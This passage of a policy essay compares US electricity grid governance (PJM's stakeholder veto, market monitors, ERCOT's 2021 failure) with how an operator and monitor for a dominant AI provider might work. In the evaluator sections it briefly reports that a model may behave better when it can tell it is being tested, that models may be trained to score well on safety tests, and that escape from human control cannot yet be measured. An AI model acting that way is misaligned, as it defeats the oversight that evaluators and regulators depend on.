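PJM revised its plan on September 23 after talks with FERC's mediators. According to Power Play NJ, the new version let a state proposal reach FERC if a majority of OPSI supported it, including at least eight states with 66 percent of the region's electricity demand. The board could block a proposal only for reliability reasons, and FERC could review that decision. The consumer advocates offered a plan with no veto over state proposals, and a coalition of member companies offered a third plan.

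On September 30 the Members Committee considered all three and approved only the companies' plan. It differed from PJM's proposals in several ways:

| Question | PJM's proposals | Members' plan |
|---|---|---|
| What else does a state proposal need after OPSI approves it? | No vote by members in the September version | Two-thirds support from members |
| Are members' votes binding? | No, in the August version | Yes, with weighted voting in lower committees too |
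| Who joins the nominating committee? | Two state appointees and an independent one | One state appointee |
| How long are directors' terms? | Nine years in August | Four years, with renomination |

PJM itself backed away from some of its August proposals during the talks, so the members were not responsible for every change. Power Play NJ calls the members' plan watered down. The group campaigns on electricity bills, but the differences are real. Under the members' plan, two sectors could block a proposal even if every state in the region supported it.

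State officials said the members had responded to a demand for a more independent board by seeking more power for themselves. The officials objected to new filing rights for members over resource adequacy and to a steering committee that members would control. Altenburg reports that Danielle Friel Otten, a Pennsylvania legislator who spoke for a bipartisan group from across the region, accused members of "voting themselves veto power over the very decisions at issue". Maryland officials were similarly disappointed (Maryland Matters, *Maryland officials say changes to electric grid governance aren’t enough*, 2026).

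The result should not have surprised FERC, which had asked the members to reduce their own power through the voting system that gave it to them. PJM's plan could pass only if sectors that benefited from the veto voted to give it up.

### The case for a veto

A veto protects members from rules that are worse than the old ones but still lawful. In the penalty example, a board with sole filing rights could raise the penalty from $9 to $12, and FERC would have to accept the change even if $9 worked better. PJM's members, not its staff, would pay for the mistake. With a veto, the board has to persuade those members first.

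Members also know their own equipment and contracts, and can often spot flaws that PJM's staff have missed. A rule that two-thirds of them accept may last longer and provoke fewer lawsuits than one the board imposes, which matters to a company deciding whether to spend a billion dollars on a power plant.

Members also cannot assume that the states would be fair, because eight states with two-thirds of the region's demand could approve a proposal that shifted costs onto the other five and Washington, DC.

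These are good reasons to consult members and to place some limit on the board and the states. They are weaker reasons for a veto, because the companies with the most expertise are often the ones a rule is supposed to restrain. A plant owner can explain how a price cap would affect investment without having the power to stop it. The veto blocks good rules as easily as bad ones, and keeping an old rule can also be expensive while data centers are adding demand so fast. New England's jump ball would address much of the members' concern by letting FERC compare their alternative with the board's proposal.

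### What FERC can do next

The members' plan is an outline, and it would take effect only if someone turned it into a formal filing and FERC accepted it. FERC could instead open a section 206 case, find PJM's governance unjust and unreasonable, and write a replacement. Lawyers disagree about how much FERC could change this way.

Former FERC chairman Joseph Kelliher (2026), in *States cannot be granted filing rights under Section 205*, urges FERC to reject a popular reform that would let states share filing rights with PJM and its transmission owners. Section 205 covers filings by public utilities, and a state is not one. PJM's plan may avoid this problem because PJM itself would file on the states' behalf.

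Peskoe, the Harvard scholar who criticized the utilities' control of PJM, takes a broader view of FERC's power. *FERC has options for modernizing PJM's governance* (Peskoe, 2026) argues that FERC's jurisdiction over transmission governance allows it to reallocate filing rights and change PJM's nominating committee. The courts have ruled against FERC on similar questions twice, in the Atlantic City case and when it tried to replace California's board. But the Members Committee's veto comes from an agreement on file with FERC, while Congress gave the utilities their filing rights directly. Votes on market rules are also more closely connected to electricity rates than the choice of directors is. FERC therefore seems to have a better chance of removing the veto than of changing who picks the board, though members would probably sue over either.

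FERC did not appear to have issued any order on PJM's governance by early December, two months after Swett's deadline. On November 2, Consumers for Better Grid's *Federal Energy Regulators Must Stand by Promises to Reform PJM* (2026) was still urging FERC to reject the members' plan and require a formal role for the states.

FERC did rule on other PJM proposals in the meantime, and one order shows how sections 205 and 206 work together. PJM wanted to buy extra power supplies as a backstop against shortages. According to Troutman Energy Report, FERC accepted the plan on September 29 but suspended it for five months and ordered a hearing on who would pay, what collateral they would post and how transmission owners could leave. It also opened a section 206 case in case the hearing led to changes. Then it encouraged PJM to skip the hearing by filing a better version under section 205. FERC could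 identify the problems quickly, but the fastest way to fix them was for PJM to write the new rule.

FERC can act on its own initiative, as it did under section 206 in its June orders on how six grid operators serve very large power users. The law firm White & Case warned that running six cases at once could make it harder for interested parties to participate. A single case about PJM would be simpler to follow but would involve a harder dispute over FERC's legal power.

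### Who should propose rules for an AI operator

AI providers can currently change their terms without asking anyone. If a government put an independent operator in charge of access to an indispensable provider's models, the government would have to decide who could change the rules afterwards. No published proposal appears to address this, so the answer has to come from the experience of grid operators.

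The operator's board should have the right to propose changes to all the access rules, and those rules should be in one document. If the provider kept control of usage limits because they depended on its chips, it could satisfy an equal-access rule and then set a limit that only its rivals would reach. Grid owners have used their remaining rights over local projects in much the same way. A legislature could give the board this right in the law that created the operator, so that a court would not later return it to the provider.

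Users would still need a way to propose rule changes that the board rejects. If an alternative to the board's proposal won 60 percent of a weighted vote, the operator could be required to submit both to the regulator, which would choose between them. Anyone could also complain that an existing rule was unfair, as they can under section 206 of the Federal Power Act. The provider should have the same right to complain but no right to block a filing.

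Binding votes would be especially risky for safety rules. Suppose an AI operator had five sectors with equal voting weight: the provider's own products, rival AI companies, essential services, other businesses and consumers. The operator wants stricter identity checks for customers of a model that can break into computer networks. The provider's product teams and its rivals would both lose sales, so they might vote against the checks. Under PJM's threshold, those two sectors could block the checks even if the other three voted for them.

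A unanimous vote by users could also be wrong. If the checks cost users $50 million a year and prevented $200 million in expected damage to people who never used the model, every sector might vote no, and the people who benefited would have no vote.

Users should therefore advise on safety and access rules, and the board should have to publish its reasons when it rejects the option they prefer. Ranked ballots, which Blumsack recommends for PJM, would make that advice more useful. PJM's members could reject 20 capacity market proposals without telling the board which one they disliked least. Because most small users would probably never vote, an AI operator should also pay for people to represent them.

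A 60-day review is fast for electricity but slow for AI. If laboratories replaced a model after eight months, the review would last a quarter of the model's time in use, and a case as long as PJM's over reserve prices would last longer than the model. A regulator could aim to approve routine access rules in two or three weeks, and let the operator adjust technical settings without approval as long as it treated all customers equally.

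An urgent safety rule could not wait even that long. If someone found a way to use the model to attack hospitals' computers, the operator should be able to restrict it within minutes. The restriction could expire after 30 days unless the regulator extended it. It should also apply to the provider's own products, so that a false alarm would hurt the provider as well as its rivals. Lifting a safety restriction should require a full review, because the operator might not be able to undo the harm if lifting it turned out to be a mistake.

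The regulator would also need more power over safety rules than FERC has under section 205. It could accept any reasonable proposal for access rules, since a poor rule would mostly cost money and the operator could correct it. But it should be able to write its own safety rules without first proving that the existing ones are unlawful. Officials could misuse this power in a dispute with the provider, so the provider and its users would need a fast appeal to a court.

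When PJM's members can't agree on a change, the old rule stays in force, which favors whoever benefits from it. An AI operator's access rules could instead expire every two years unless the board renewed them, so the companies that gained from a rule would have to defend it.

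## The market monitor

A board that has to renew its rules every two years needs evidence of whether they work, and it shouldn't have to rely on the companies that profit from the rules to provide it. On the grid, the market monitor provides that evidence. The monitor also criticizes the operator that pays it, which led to disputes at PJM and MISO that FERC had to settle.

### From offers to referrals

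The monitor receives most of the data the operator uses to run the market, including each plant's offers, fuel costs, outages and ownership. It can also ask companies for records such as fuel bills and maintenance logs. Its analysts look for companies that create a shortage on purpose, either by pricing a plant so high that it won't run or by claiming it has broken down.

Suppose a company owns 500 megawatts of plants that cost $20 per megawatt-hour to run, and the market price is $40. At full output it makes $10,000 an hour after running costs. If it falsely reports that a 50-megawatt unit has failed and the price rises to $60, it makes $40 per megawatt-hour on the remaining 450 megawatts, or $18,000 an hour. A real breakdown would raise the price just as much, so a single outage is little evidence of manipulation. The monitor would check the repair records and whether the unit tends to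 fail on days when an outage raises the company's profit.

Operators limit excessive offers before they set the price. In PJM, software tests suppliers for market power and caps the offers of those that fail, while the monitor reviews the cost figures behind the caps. MISO and New York instead compare each offer with an estimate of what it would be in a competitive market. If the estimate is $40 and the offer is $45, the operator leaves the offer unchanged. If the offer is $200, the operator calculates how much it would raise the market price, and replaces it with the $40 estimate if the effect is large.

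A monitor refers suspected violations to FERC's enforcement staff, who investigate. It can't fine anyone itself. In 2013 a JPMorgan subsidiary agreed to pay $410 million to settle a case that began with referrals from the monitors in California and the Midwest. FERC found that the company had used a dozen bidding strategies to collect inflated payments.

Monitors also publish regular reports on how the market performs and recommend changes to the rules. These reports can embarrass the operator as well as the companies. After the 2021 storm, the Texas monitor found that the grid operator had kept prices too high for too long.

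### The three pivotal supplier test

In the opening dispatch example, only the old plant inside the city could supply the last 100 megawatts. Its owner asked for $90 per megawatt-hour but could have asked for $900.

PJM's test for this kind of power asks whether the market could meet demand without the supplier in question and the two largest other suppliers:

score = (total supply − two largest suppliers − tested supplier) ÷ demand

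A supplier fails if its score is 1 or below. Suppose the plants that can relieve an overloaded line offer 110 megawatts in total, and the operator needs 90. The two largest suppliers have 30 and 25 megawatts, and the tested supplier has 15. Without these three, 40 megawatts remain. Dividing that by the 90 needed gives a score of about 0.44, so the supplier fails.

This supplier has little power on its own, because the others could still offer 95 megawatts without it, which is enough. But the same three companies meet in the same market every day, and each can learn that high offers from the other two make its own high offer safe. They could raise prices this way without speaking to one another.

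A supplier can fail the test because of its rivals' size, and it might fairly object to that. To pass, it would need total supply to exceed 160 megawatts, almost 1.8 times demand, and small areas behind a congested line rarely have that much. But failing costs an honest supplier little, because PJM generally caps a failing plant's offer at its running cost plus 10 percent. The owner of a plant that costs $40 to run can still ask for $44, so the cap wouldn't affect an offer of $42.

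The cap depends on accurate cost figures. If the price of gas jumps at noon and the plant's real cost rises to $70, a cap of $44 would make it run at a loss. A supplier could also overstate its costs to raise its cap, so the monitor asks for fuel bills.

### PJM's monitor accuses his managers

Joseph Bowring ran PJM's market monitoring unit as a PJM employee. In 2006 PJM asked FERC to let it end the unit's authority to send companies demand letters or, in FERC's words, ask them to "discontinue actions". PJM argued that enforcement belonged with the regulator. That position is defensible, but the change left the monitor more dependent on reports, and problems with those reports soon followed.

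According to Giberson's *PJM Market Monitor Reports Interference from Management*, Bowring accused PJM's management of interfering with the unit's work at a FERC conference in April 2007. PJM was then the only regional market in the country without an external monitor or official outside adviser. According to Electricity Forum's *Let's see why grid watchdog barked*, Bowring claimed his bosses had kept him quiet about odd prices and unusually high profits among power plant owners. FERC asked for an affidavit and documents. These showed a "contentious and testy relationship going back years", according to Electricity Forum's *PJM electric grid's watchdog says he was muzzled*.

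On April 23, the organization of state utility commissions in PJM's region and eight of the commissions filed a complaint alleging violations of the part of PJM's tariff that protected the monitor's independence (*Notice of Complaint*, 2007). A group of PJM's customers led by Allegheny Electric Cooperative filed another complaint.

PJM denied all the allegations, accused Bowring of distorting facts, and urged FERC to dismiss the complaint promptly. About a month later, it offered to settle. It proposed to move the monitoring work to an outside firm, ask Bowring to run it, and give up the power to end the contract without FERC's approval, according to Knowledge Problem's *PJM Wants to Reorganize Market Monitoring Unit, Move On*. PJM modeled the plan on MISO's arrangement. FERC's *Order on Offer of Settlement and Complaints* (2007) reports that the complainants opposed the offer but were willing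 to negotiate over parts of it.

In that order, FERC found that PJM had not violated its tariff. But Mondaq's *FERC Issues Order on PJM Market Monitor Independence* reported that FERC's chairman, Joseph Kelliher, said there was "significant tension" that could compromise the monitor's ability to do the job. Bowring had said that management saw the monitor as "first an employee of PJM with all the duties of an employee". Even if no manager had broken a rule, an employee's duty to follow instructions was hard to reconcile with the monitor's duty to criticize the people giving them.

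The parties settled in December. Bowring would form an outside company and head it under a six-year contract, according to Knowledge Problem's *PJM Settles Market Monitoring Dispute, Bowring to Lead External Market Monitoring Unit*. The company is called Monitoring Analytics. Under a separate agreement on data access, state commissions could receive confidential information from PJM or the monitor if they certified to FERC that they could protect it, as ElectricNet (2008) reported. When FERC ruled on the settlement in 2008, it noted that the new documents defined the roles of the monitor, the board and management much more specifically.

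Later that year, FERC applied part of this lesson nationally in Order 719. A monitor would normally report to the operator's board instead of its managers, and the operator had to give the monitor the data and staff it needed.

### Staff or contractors

FERC still allows both internal and external monitors. California keeps its monitor on staff, PJM and MISO hire outside firms, and New England has one of each.

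Staff monitors see problems early because they can walk over to the engineers who wrote the software and ask why a price looks odd. But they depend on the operator for their pay, promotion and pensions. Outside firms pay their own staff. Potomac Economics, MISO's monitor, also works for other grid operators, so it could survive the loss of one client. But outside firms charge for their work, so they gain when their remit grows, and they have to negotiate their next contract with the organization they criticize. Even if the operator can't dismiss a firm without FERC's approval, the two still have to agree on how much money and data the next contract will provide.

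### MISO disputes what its monitor may review

MISO's dispute was about the scope of an external monitor's review. In December 2024, MISO's board approved a set of transmission lines known as Tranche 2.1, with an estimated capital cost of $21.8 billion. MISO expected $1.80 to $3.50 in benefits for every dollar of cost. David Patton, who leads the monitoring work at Potomac Economics, estimated less than 40 cents and called MISO's planning "highly biased in favor of over-building transmission", as Utility Dive reported.

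Reviewing plans for new lines is very different from catching a plant owner who fakes a breakdown, but Potomac Economics (2025) justified the review by planning's effect on the market. Building unnecessary lines would discourage companies from investing in power plants and batteries that could relieve congestion much more cheaply. This was the same choice as the earlier one between a $50 million line and a $30 million battery, on a much larger scale.

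In May 2025 MISO asked FERC to rule that its tariff limited the monitor's role in planning. MISO argued that it did not have to pay for what it called "unsolicited" work, according to S&P Global. Transmission owners including Ameren, Duke Energy and Entergy supported MISO. They had money at stake, since utilities earn a return on lines they build, but MISO had a reasonable point about cost. Users pay for both MISO's planners and the monitor, and when the two disagree about the next few decades, there is no particular reason to trust the monitor's forecast over the planners'.

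State regulators and consumer advocates opposed MISO. According to Utility Dive, the Illinois attorney general's office told FERC that a monitor who does only requested work "defeats the very purpose" of having one. Other operators' monitors also supported Patton, according to RTO Insider's *MISO IMM Contends he Should Have Role in Tx Planning Oversight*.

FERC ruled against MISO on July 18, 2025, finding that the tariff "unambiguously" let the monitor review planning. Utility Dive reported that the chairman, Mark Christie, praised Patton for doing work that takes "a willingness to put his job on the line". Commissioner David Rosner agreed about the tariff but wanted the monitor to stick to assessing the results of MISO's planning. In a separate statement published by FERC, Rosner said he was disappointed that MISO and its monitor had not resolved the matter themselves. FERC had earlier failed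 to agree on whether to require independent monitors for transmission, and Rosner did not want this ruling to create one indirectly.

FERC's ruling let Patton do the analysis but did not decide whether it was correct. Several state commissions have since asked FERC to overturn the plan, and Potomac Economics filed comments supporting their criticism of the plan's benefits. A new ratepayer group then questioned the monitor's contacts with those commissions, and MISO's board opened a review of best practices for the monitor, according to RTO Insider's *Group Raises Questions over MISO IMM Involvement in $22B Tx Plan Complaint*. The review might be ordinary good management, but it could also look like a warning to a monitor who had just won a ruling against the operator at FERC. The board could have avoided that impression by asking FERC to run the review.

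### Outside evaluators in AI laboratories

AI laboratories have also recently given outside evaluators access, mainly to judge safety. None of these evaluators appears to check whether a provider treats rival customers fairly.

Evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses too much, because a model can cause harm inside the company months before release, the risk depends partly on the company's own controls, and a model may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. Apollo is a safety laboratory that does such evaluations, so it stands to gain work from embedding evaluators in AI companies, but a grid monitor who saw only the final price would have a similar complaint.

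In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive this access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require certain redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment.

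METR wrote its October 20 review under an earlier, weaker arrangement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

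METR had much better access for its next report but could say much less about what it saw. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list the kinds of important evidence it had to leave out.

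Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That concern is plausible for data on how to build models faster. But readers have to trust METR's judgment on the points hardest to judge. A grid monitor also keeps companies' costs secret, but FERC can see them.

A committee of the British House of Commons ran into this problem within weeks. It asked Anthropic for the full report on November 27. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Irish operations, refused on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. PJM's 2007 settlement addressed this problem by letting state commissions see confidential data if they could show that they would protect it.

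OpenAI's program is narrower. On November 16 it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a research laboratory) and Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of models). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception. The assessors publish their own findings, but according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had already asked for time to fix problems before publication.

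Safety researchers told NPR that this fell far short of the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly what limits OpenAI had placed on its work, so readers can better judge how far to rely on its findings.

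### Payment, dismissal and secrets

| | PJM's monitor | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | PJM, which passes the cost on to users | METR's other funders, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models |
| Who can end the work | PJM, but only with FERC's approval under its 2007 plan | Anthropic |
| What the monitor can see | Companies' offers, costs and outages, and PJM's market data | Internal data, documents and tools |
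| Who can remove material | PJM cannot alter findings, but confidentiality rules protect companies' data | Anthropic, though METR can disclose that it did |
| Who else sees the secrets | FERC, and state commissions that can protect them | Anthropic has refused a parliamentary committee |

METR is more financially independent of the company it evaluates than PJM's monitor is of PJM. It took no money from Anthropic for the November study, and it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. An evaluator with that much money from other sources can risk losing one laboratory's goodwill.

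METR needs access to Anthropic's models because without it there is nothing to evaluate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argued that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. The point about revocation is stronger. Anthropic showed that it could choose its examiners when it declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*).

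METR's published work doesn't suggest that friendship with Anthropic has kept it from criticizing the company. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic allowed METR to publish that too. A finding that threatened a product launch would be a harder case, and nobody knows yet how METR or Anthropic would handle it.

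The monitor of an indispensable provider would need a position secured by law instead of goodwill. The regulator could appoint the monitor for six years, collect the cost from all users, and allow dismissal only with its approval. The monitor would give the regulator every report in full and publish a version without trade secrets. If the provider wanted to remove more, it would have to persuade the regulator. The monitor's remit should explicitly cover the provider's plans for chips and training. Otherwise, a provider that wanted less scrutiny could argue, as MISO did, that planning was outside the monitor's remit.

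Giving more people access would also increase the risk of secrets leaking. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to publicly available models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A monitor could reduce the risk by working on the provider's premises and never taking copies of the model weights.

### What an AI monitor could measure

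Discrimination would be the easiest thing to measure, at least in speed and reliability. The provider's logs record when each request arrived, which model answered it, how long it took and whether it failed. Suppose 1 percent of requests from the provider's own coding tool fail, compared with 1.3 percent from a rival's. With about 20,000 comparable requests from each, which a large provider handles very quickly, a standard statistical test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. The argument would be over which requests were comparable, since a rival that sends longer documents will get slower answers even from a fair provider.

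A provider could disadvantage a rival in ways the monitor can't see in logs, such as quietly answering the rival's requests with a cheaper version of the model or delaying telling it about a new feature. The monitor could pose as an ordinary customer, send the same difficult tasks through several accounts and compare the answers. It could also check when the provider's product teams and outside developers first received each model.

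Reported downtime depends on how the provider counts outages. A promise of 99.9 percent availability allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. If 5 percent of requests fail for ten hours, the average customer loses the equivalent of 30 minutes, which is within that limit, but a hospital whose requests are all among that 5 percent loses ten hours. The monitor should therefore report outages for the worst-affected groups of users as well as the average.

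Capacity would be harder to monitor. On a grid, engineers know roughly how much power a plant can produce, so a monitor can compare that with what its owner offers. A chip's output depends on the model, the length of each request and how many requests the software handles at once. A monitor could still count chips. Finding 10,000 idle while the provider told rivals it was full would be good evidence of withholding. An independent count might also have settled the disagreement between Anthropic and the White House over whether Anthropic had enough computing power to offer Mythos more widely.

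The provider could get around a test for idle chips by using spare chips to train its next model. There is no agreed measure of how much training is legitimate while customers wait. The monitor could ask the provider to declare in advance how it would divide its chips between training and serving customers, and then investigate any change that coincided with a rival's launch.

The pivotal supplier test would apply to AI in a simpler form. All three leading laboratories would probably fail the three-supplier version, because the rest of the market is months behind, so the single-supplier version is more useful. In the earlier example of a provider that handles half of all queries, rivals could meet only 60 percent of total demand without it. The provider's score would be 0.6, so it would be pivotal by itself.

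A cap at running cost plus 10 percent would not work for an AI provider. Power plants can recover their construction costs when a more expensive plant sets the price, and many also receive capacity payments. In the earlier example, a query cost 1 cent to answer, and training cost $5 billion a year. At 1.1 cents each, a trillion queries would bring in $11 billion, which is $4 billion less than the provider's total cost. A market monitor for AI could compare what the provider charges different customers, but it couldn't use the grid's formula to decide what the price should be.

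Safety claims have the weakest measures of all. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on various tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Even the pace of Anthropic's progress, a more limited question, was hard to measure. Bot Mutiny reported that METR's main estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but that other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When a supplier fails PJM's test with a score of 0.44, everyone can check the arithmetic, but there is no comparable test for a claim that a model is safe to release.

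A monitor could check more modest claims in the meantime. If a provider says that it screens every customer of a dangerous model, the monitor can pick 200 of those customers at random and look for their screening records. If the provider failed to screen 2 percent of the model's customers, the sample would have about a 98 percent chance of including at least one of them. The monitor can also check whether the provider reported incidents on time and applied the same safeguards to its own products as to its customers'. These checks would catch a provider that broke its own safety rules or enforced them only against its rivals, but they would not prove the model safe.

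## Who answers when the operator fails

A monitor can show that an operator has failed, but it can't punish anyone or compensate those who suffered. After a winter storm in February 2021, the Texas market monitor told state regulators that the grid operator, ERCOT, had overpriced electricity by $16 billion. The regulators let the prices stand, and the state's highest court later protected ERCOT from most lawsuits.

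### Fining a nonprofit

When a regulator fines an ordinary company, its shareholders lose money and have a reason to replace bad managers. A nonprofit grid operator has no shareholders, and it recovers its costs from the people who use the grid. In the earlier example, an operator spent $400 million a year and charged 50 cents per megawatt-hour. If it passed on a $40 million fine, the fee would rise to 55 cents for a year, and the customers who had lost power would pay it. If the regulator forbade this, the operator would have to spend less on the engineers and software that keep the grid running, because it has no other income.

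US operators' tariffs also commonly limit their liability for damage, often making them liable only for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. There is good reason for a limit, because the damage from a major failure can far exceed what an operator could pay. According to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the outages cost the Texas economy $80 billion to $130 billion. The operator in the example would need 200 years of revenue to pay even the lower figure. But the limit also means that a careless operator pays for almost none of the damage it causes.

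Other checks have to make up for this. A regulator can order changes or enforce the reliability standards written by NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. Injured customers can sue, legislators can rewrite the law, and the board can dismiss managers. Members can threaten to leave, as transmission owners in PJM have, but a household can't switch grids without moving. Texas tried most of these checks after the storm.

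### Four minutes below 59.4 hertz

American grids run at a frequency of 60 hertz, or 60 cycles of alternating current a second. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, power plants disconnect to protect their equipment, which makes the shortage worse.

ERCOT knew from forecasts that arctic air was coming. Demand reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts on the evening of February 14, and after midnight plants began failing faster than the control room could respond. The operators ordered utilities to cut off customers in larger and larger blocks, as FERC and NERC's minute-by-minute account shows:

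| Time on February 15 | Frequency (hertz) | Total cuts ordered (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 59.944 | 1,000 |
| 1:45 a.m. | 59.820 | 2,000 |
| 1:50 a.m. | 59.496 | 5,000 |
| 1:55 a.m. | 59.306 | 8,500 |
| 2:02 a.m. | Above 60 | 10,500 |

At 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, which started a nine-minute timer on many plants' protective equipment. The frequency stayed below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If the timer had run out, about 17,000 megawatts of generation would have disconnected, and the whole ERCOT grid might have lost power.

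The cuts grew to 20,000 megawatts by that evening and lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power in freezing weather, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most of them because of the outages. The causes of death included hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions that the cold made worse.

The control room's decisions that night probably prevented a much bigger disaster. Several organizations shared responsibility for the worst failures, which came earlier. Across Texas and neighboring states, frozen equipment and fuel problems caused three-quarters of the plant failures. FERC and NERC had been recommending better winter preparation since 2011, yet 81 percent of the freeze-related failures happened at temperatures the plants were supposedly designed to withstand. Companies in Texas had to declare to ERCOT that they had prepared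 for winter, and about 82 percent of those that filed declarations had at least one generating unit fail or lose output because of freezing. FERC and NERC questioned how ERCOT evaluated the declarations and how the state's utility commission enforced the rules.

Texas also keeps its grid largely separate from the rest of the country, so ERCOT could import only slightly more than 1,000 megawatts. MISO imported nearly 13,000 megawatts from its eastern neighbors at the peak. MISO and the Southwest Power Pool had to cut off far fewer customers than ERCOT did.

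Peter Lake chaired the Texas utility commission after the storm and now works at the White House. He told FERC in July 2026 that ERCOT's old structure and stakeholder process were the root cause of its failure, according to Tamborrino and colleagues. Power companies on the old board had a reason to avoid expensive winter rules. But the commission and the legislature could have imposed those rules at any time in the ten years after 2011, so the board was not solely to blame.

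### The price that stayed at $9,000

During the cuts, the utility commission ordered ERCOT to set the wholesale price at $9,000 per megawatt-hour. S&P Global explained that this was the commission's estimate of the value of lost load, meaning what a megawatt-hour is worth to customers who go without it. The price was meant to bring every working plant into service.

ERCOT ended the last power cuts at 11:55 p.m. on February 17 but held the price at $9,000 until 9 a.m. on February 19. The market monitor, Potomac Economics (2021), said the price should have come down when the cuts ended, and estimated that ERCOT overpriced energy by $16 billion over those 33 hours.

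Correcting the price would not have saved consumers $16 billion, because many suppliers owned plants or had bought power in advance. After allowing for this as far as its data permitted, the monitor calculated that its proposed corrections would shift $5.1 billion between companies:

- $3.2 billion for energy that companies bought and sold in the real-time market.
- $1 billion in payments to plants for profits they "lost" by not producing energy that nobody needed.
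- $900 million for standby reserves, which ERCOT had priced above $9,000.

A company that had not bought power in advance could be ruined. Suppose a retailer had to buy 100 megawatts for all 33 hours and had promised customers a price of $100 per megawatt-hour. It would have paid $29.7 million for power it sold for $330,000. The Texas Tribune's *ERCOT overcharged power companies $16 billion for electricity during winter freeze* (2021) reported that some retailers were already filing for bankruptcy and that at least $1.5 billion could be passed on to retailers and their customers.

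On March 3 the commission told ERCOT to recover payments for reserves that plants never delivered (Mondaq's *More Polar Vortex 2021 Fallout and Texas Two Step*). Two days later, it declined to correct the energy price (Ferman, 2021).

Changing prices after the fact does create new losers, because traders had settled other contracts at the original prices. The monitor conceded that the harm from reversing those prices was growing by the day. On March 11 it proposed that the commission at least correct the last two items on the list. This was a reasonable compromise, because even a company that had bought all its power in advance could not have protected itself against those charges. The episode also shows how quickly a remedy becomes harder to apply, since the delay was already an argument against a correction when the monitor first asked for one, two weeks after the error.

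### Resignations, a new law and immunity

ERCOT's chair and several other directors resigned in late February, and the board dismissed the chief executive, Bill Magness, in early March. By mid-March, all three utility commissioners had resigned or announced that they would, including Arthur D'Andrea, whom the governor had made chair about two weeks earlier. These departures compensated nobody, and they came long before investigators had established who was responsible for what.

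The legislature took until June to respond with Senate Bill 3, which required power plants and important gas facilities to prepare for extreme weather and submit to inspections. The bill also called for drills in cutting off customers and a map of the electricity supply chain, so that utilities would know which gas facilities to keep supplied with power. These measures addressed the causes identified in the federal report more directly than the new method of choosing ERCOT's board did.

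Compensation was a matter for the courts. In June 2023 the Texas Supreme Court decided two cases together. In one, San Antonio's utility, CPS Energy, alleged that ERCOT had underpaid it to cover losses from other companies' unpaid bills (Supreme Court of Texas, 2023). CPS sued for breach of contract and negligence, among other claims (TCJL's *SCOTX splits 5-4 over whether ERCOT has sovereign immunity*). In the other case, which predated the storm, Panda Power, an investor in power plants, alleged that ERCOT's published forecasts had misled it.

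The court ruled 5–4 that ERCOT provides an essential governmental service and therefore has sovereign immunity, which shields government bodies from most civil suits. The Texas Tribune's *ERCOT can’t be sued over power grid failures during 2021 winter storm* (2023) reported that the ruling would probably free ERCOT from suits by thousands of Texans over deaths, injuries and damage, unless their lawyers found another way to pursue the claims.

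The majority responded to the objection that immunity would leave ERCOT unaccountable. It wrote that ERCOT "is accountable to the state" and that the legislature was dealing with its shortcomings. It added that immunity would not block claims under the constitution. The dissenters noted that the court had never before given immunity to a "purely private entity", according to JD Supra.

The majority's answer works for future rules, and electricity customers would have paid any damages against ERCOT anyway. But a legislature's improvements to winter preparation don't help a family that has already lost someone. A lawsuit can also force an organization to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, and immunity usually ends the case before that happens. A law creating an AI operator should therefore specify when people can sue it, so that a court does not have to decide after the first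 disaster.

### An operator with shareholders

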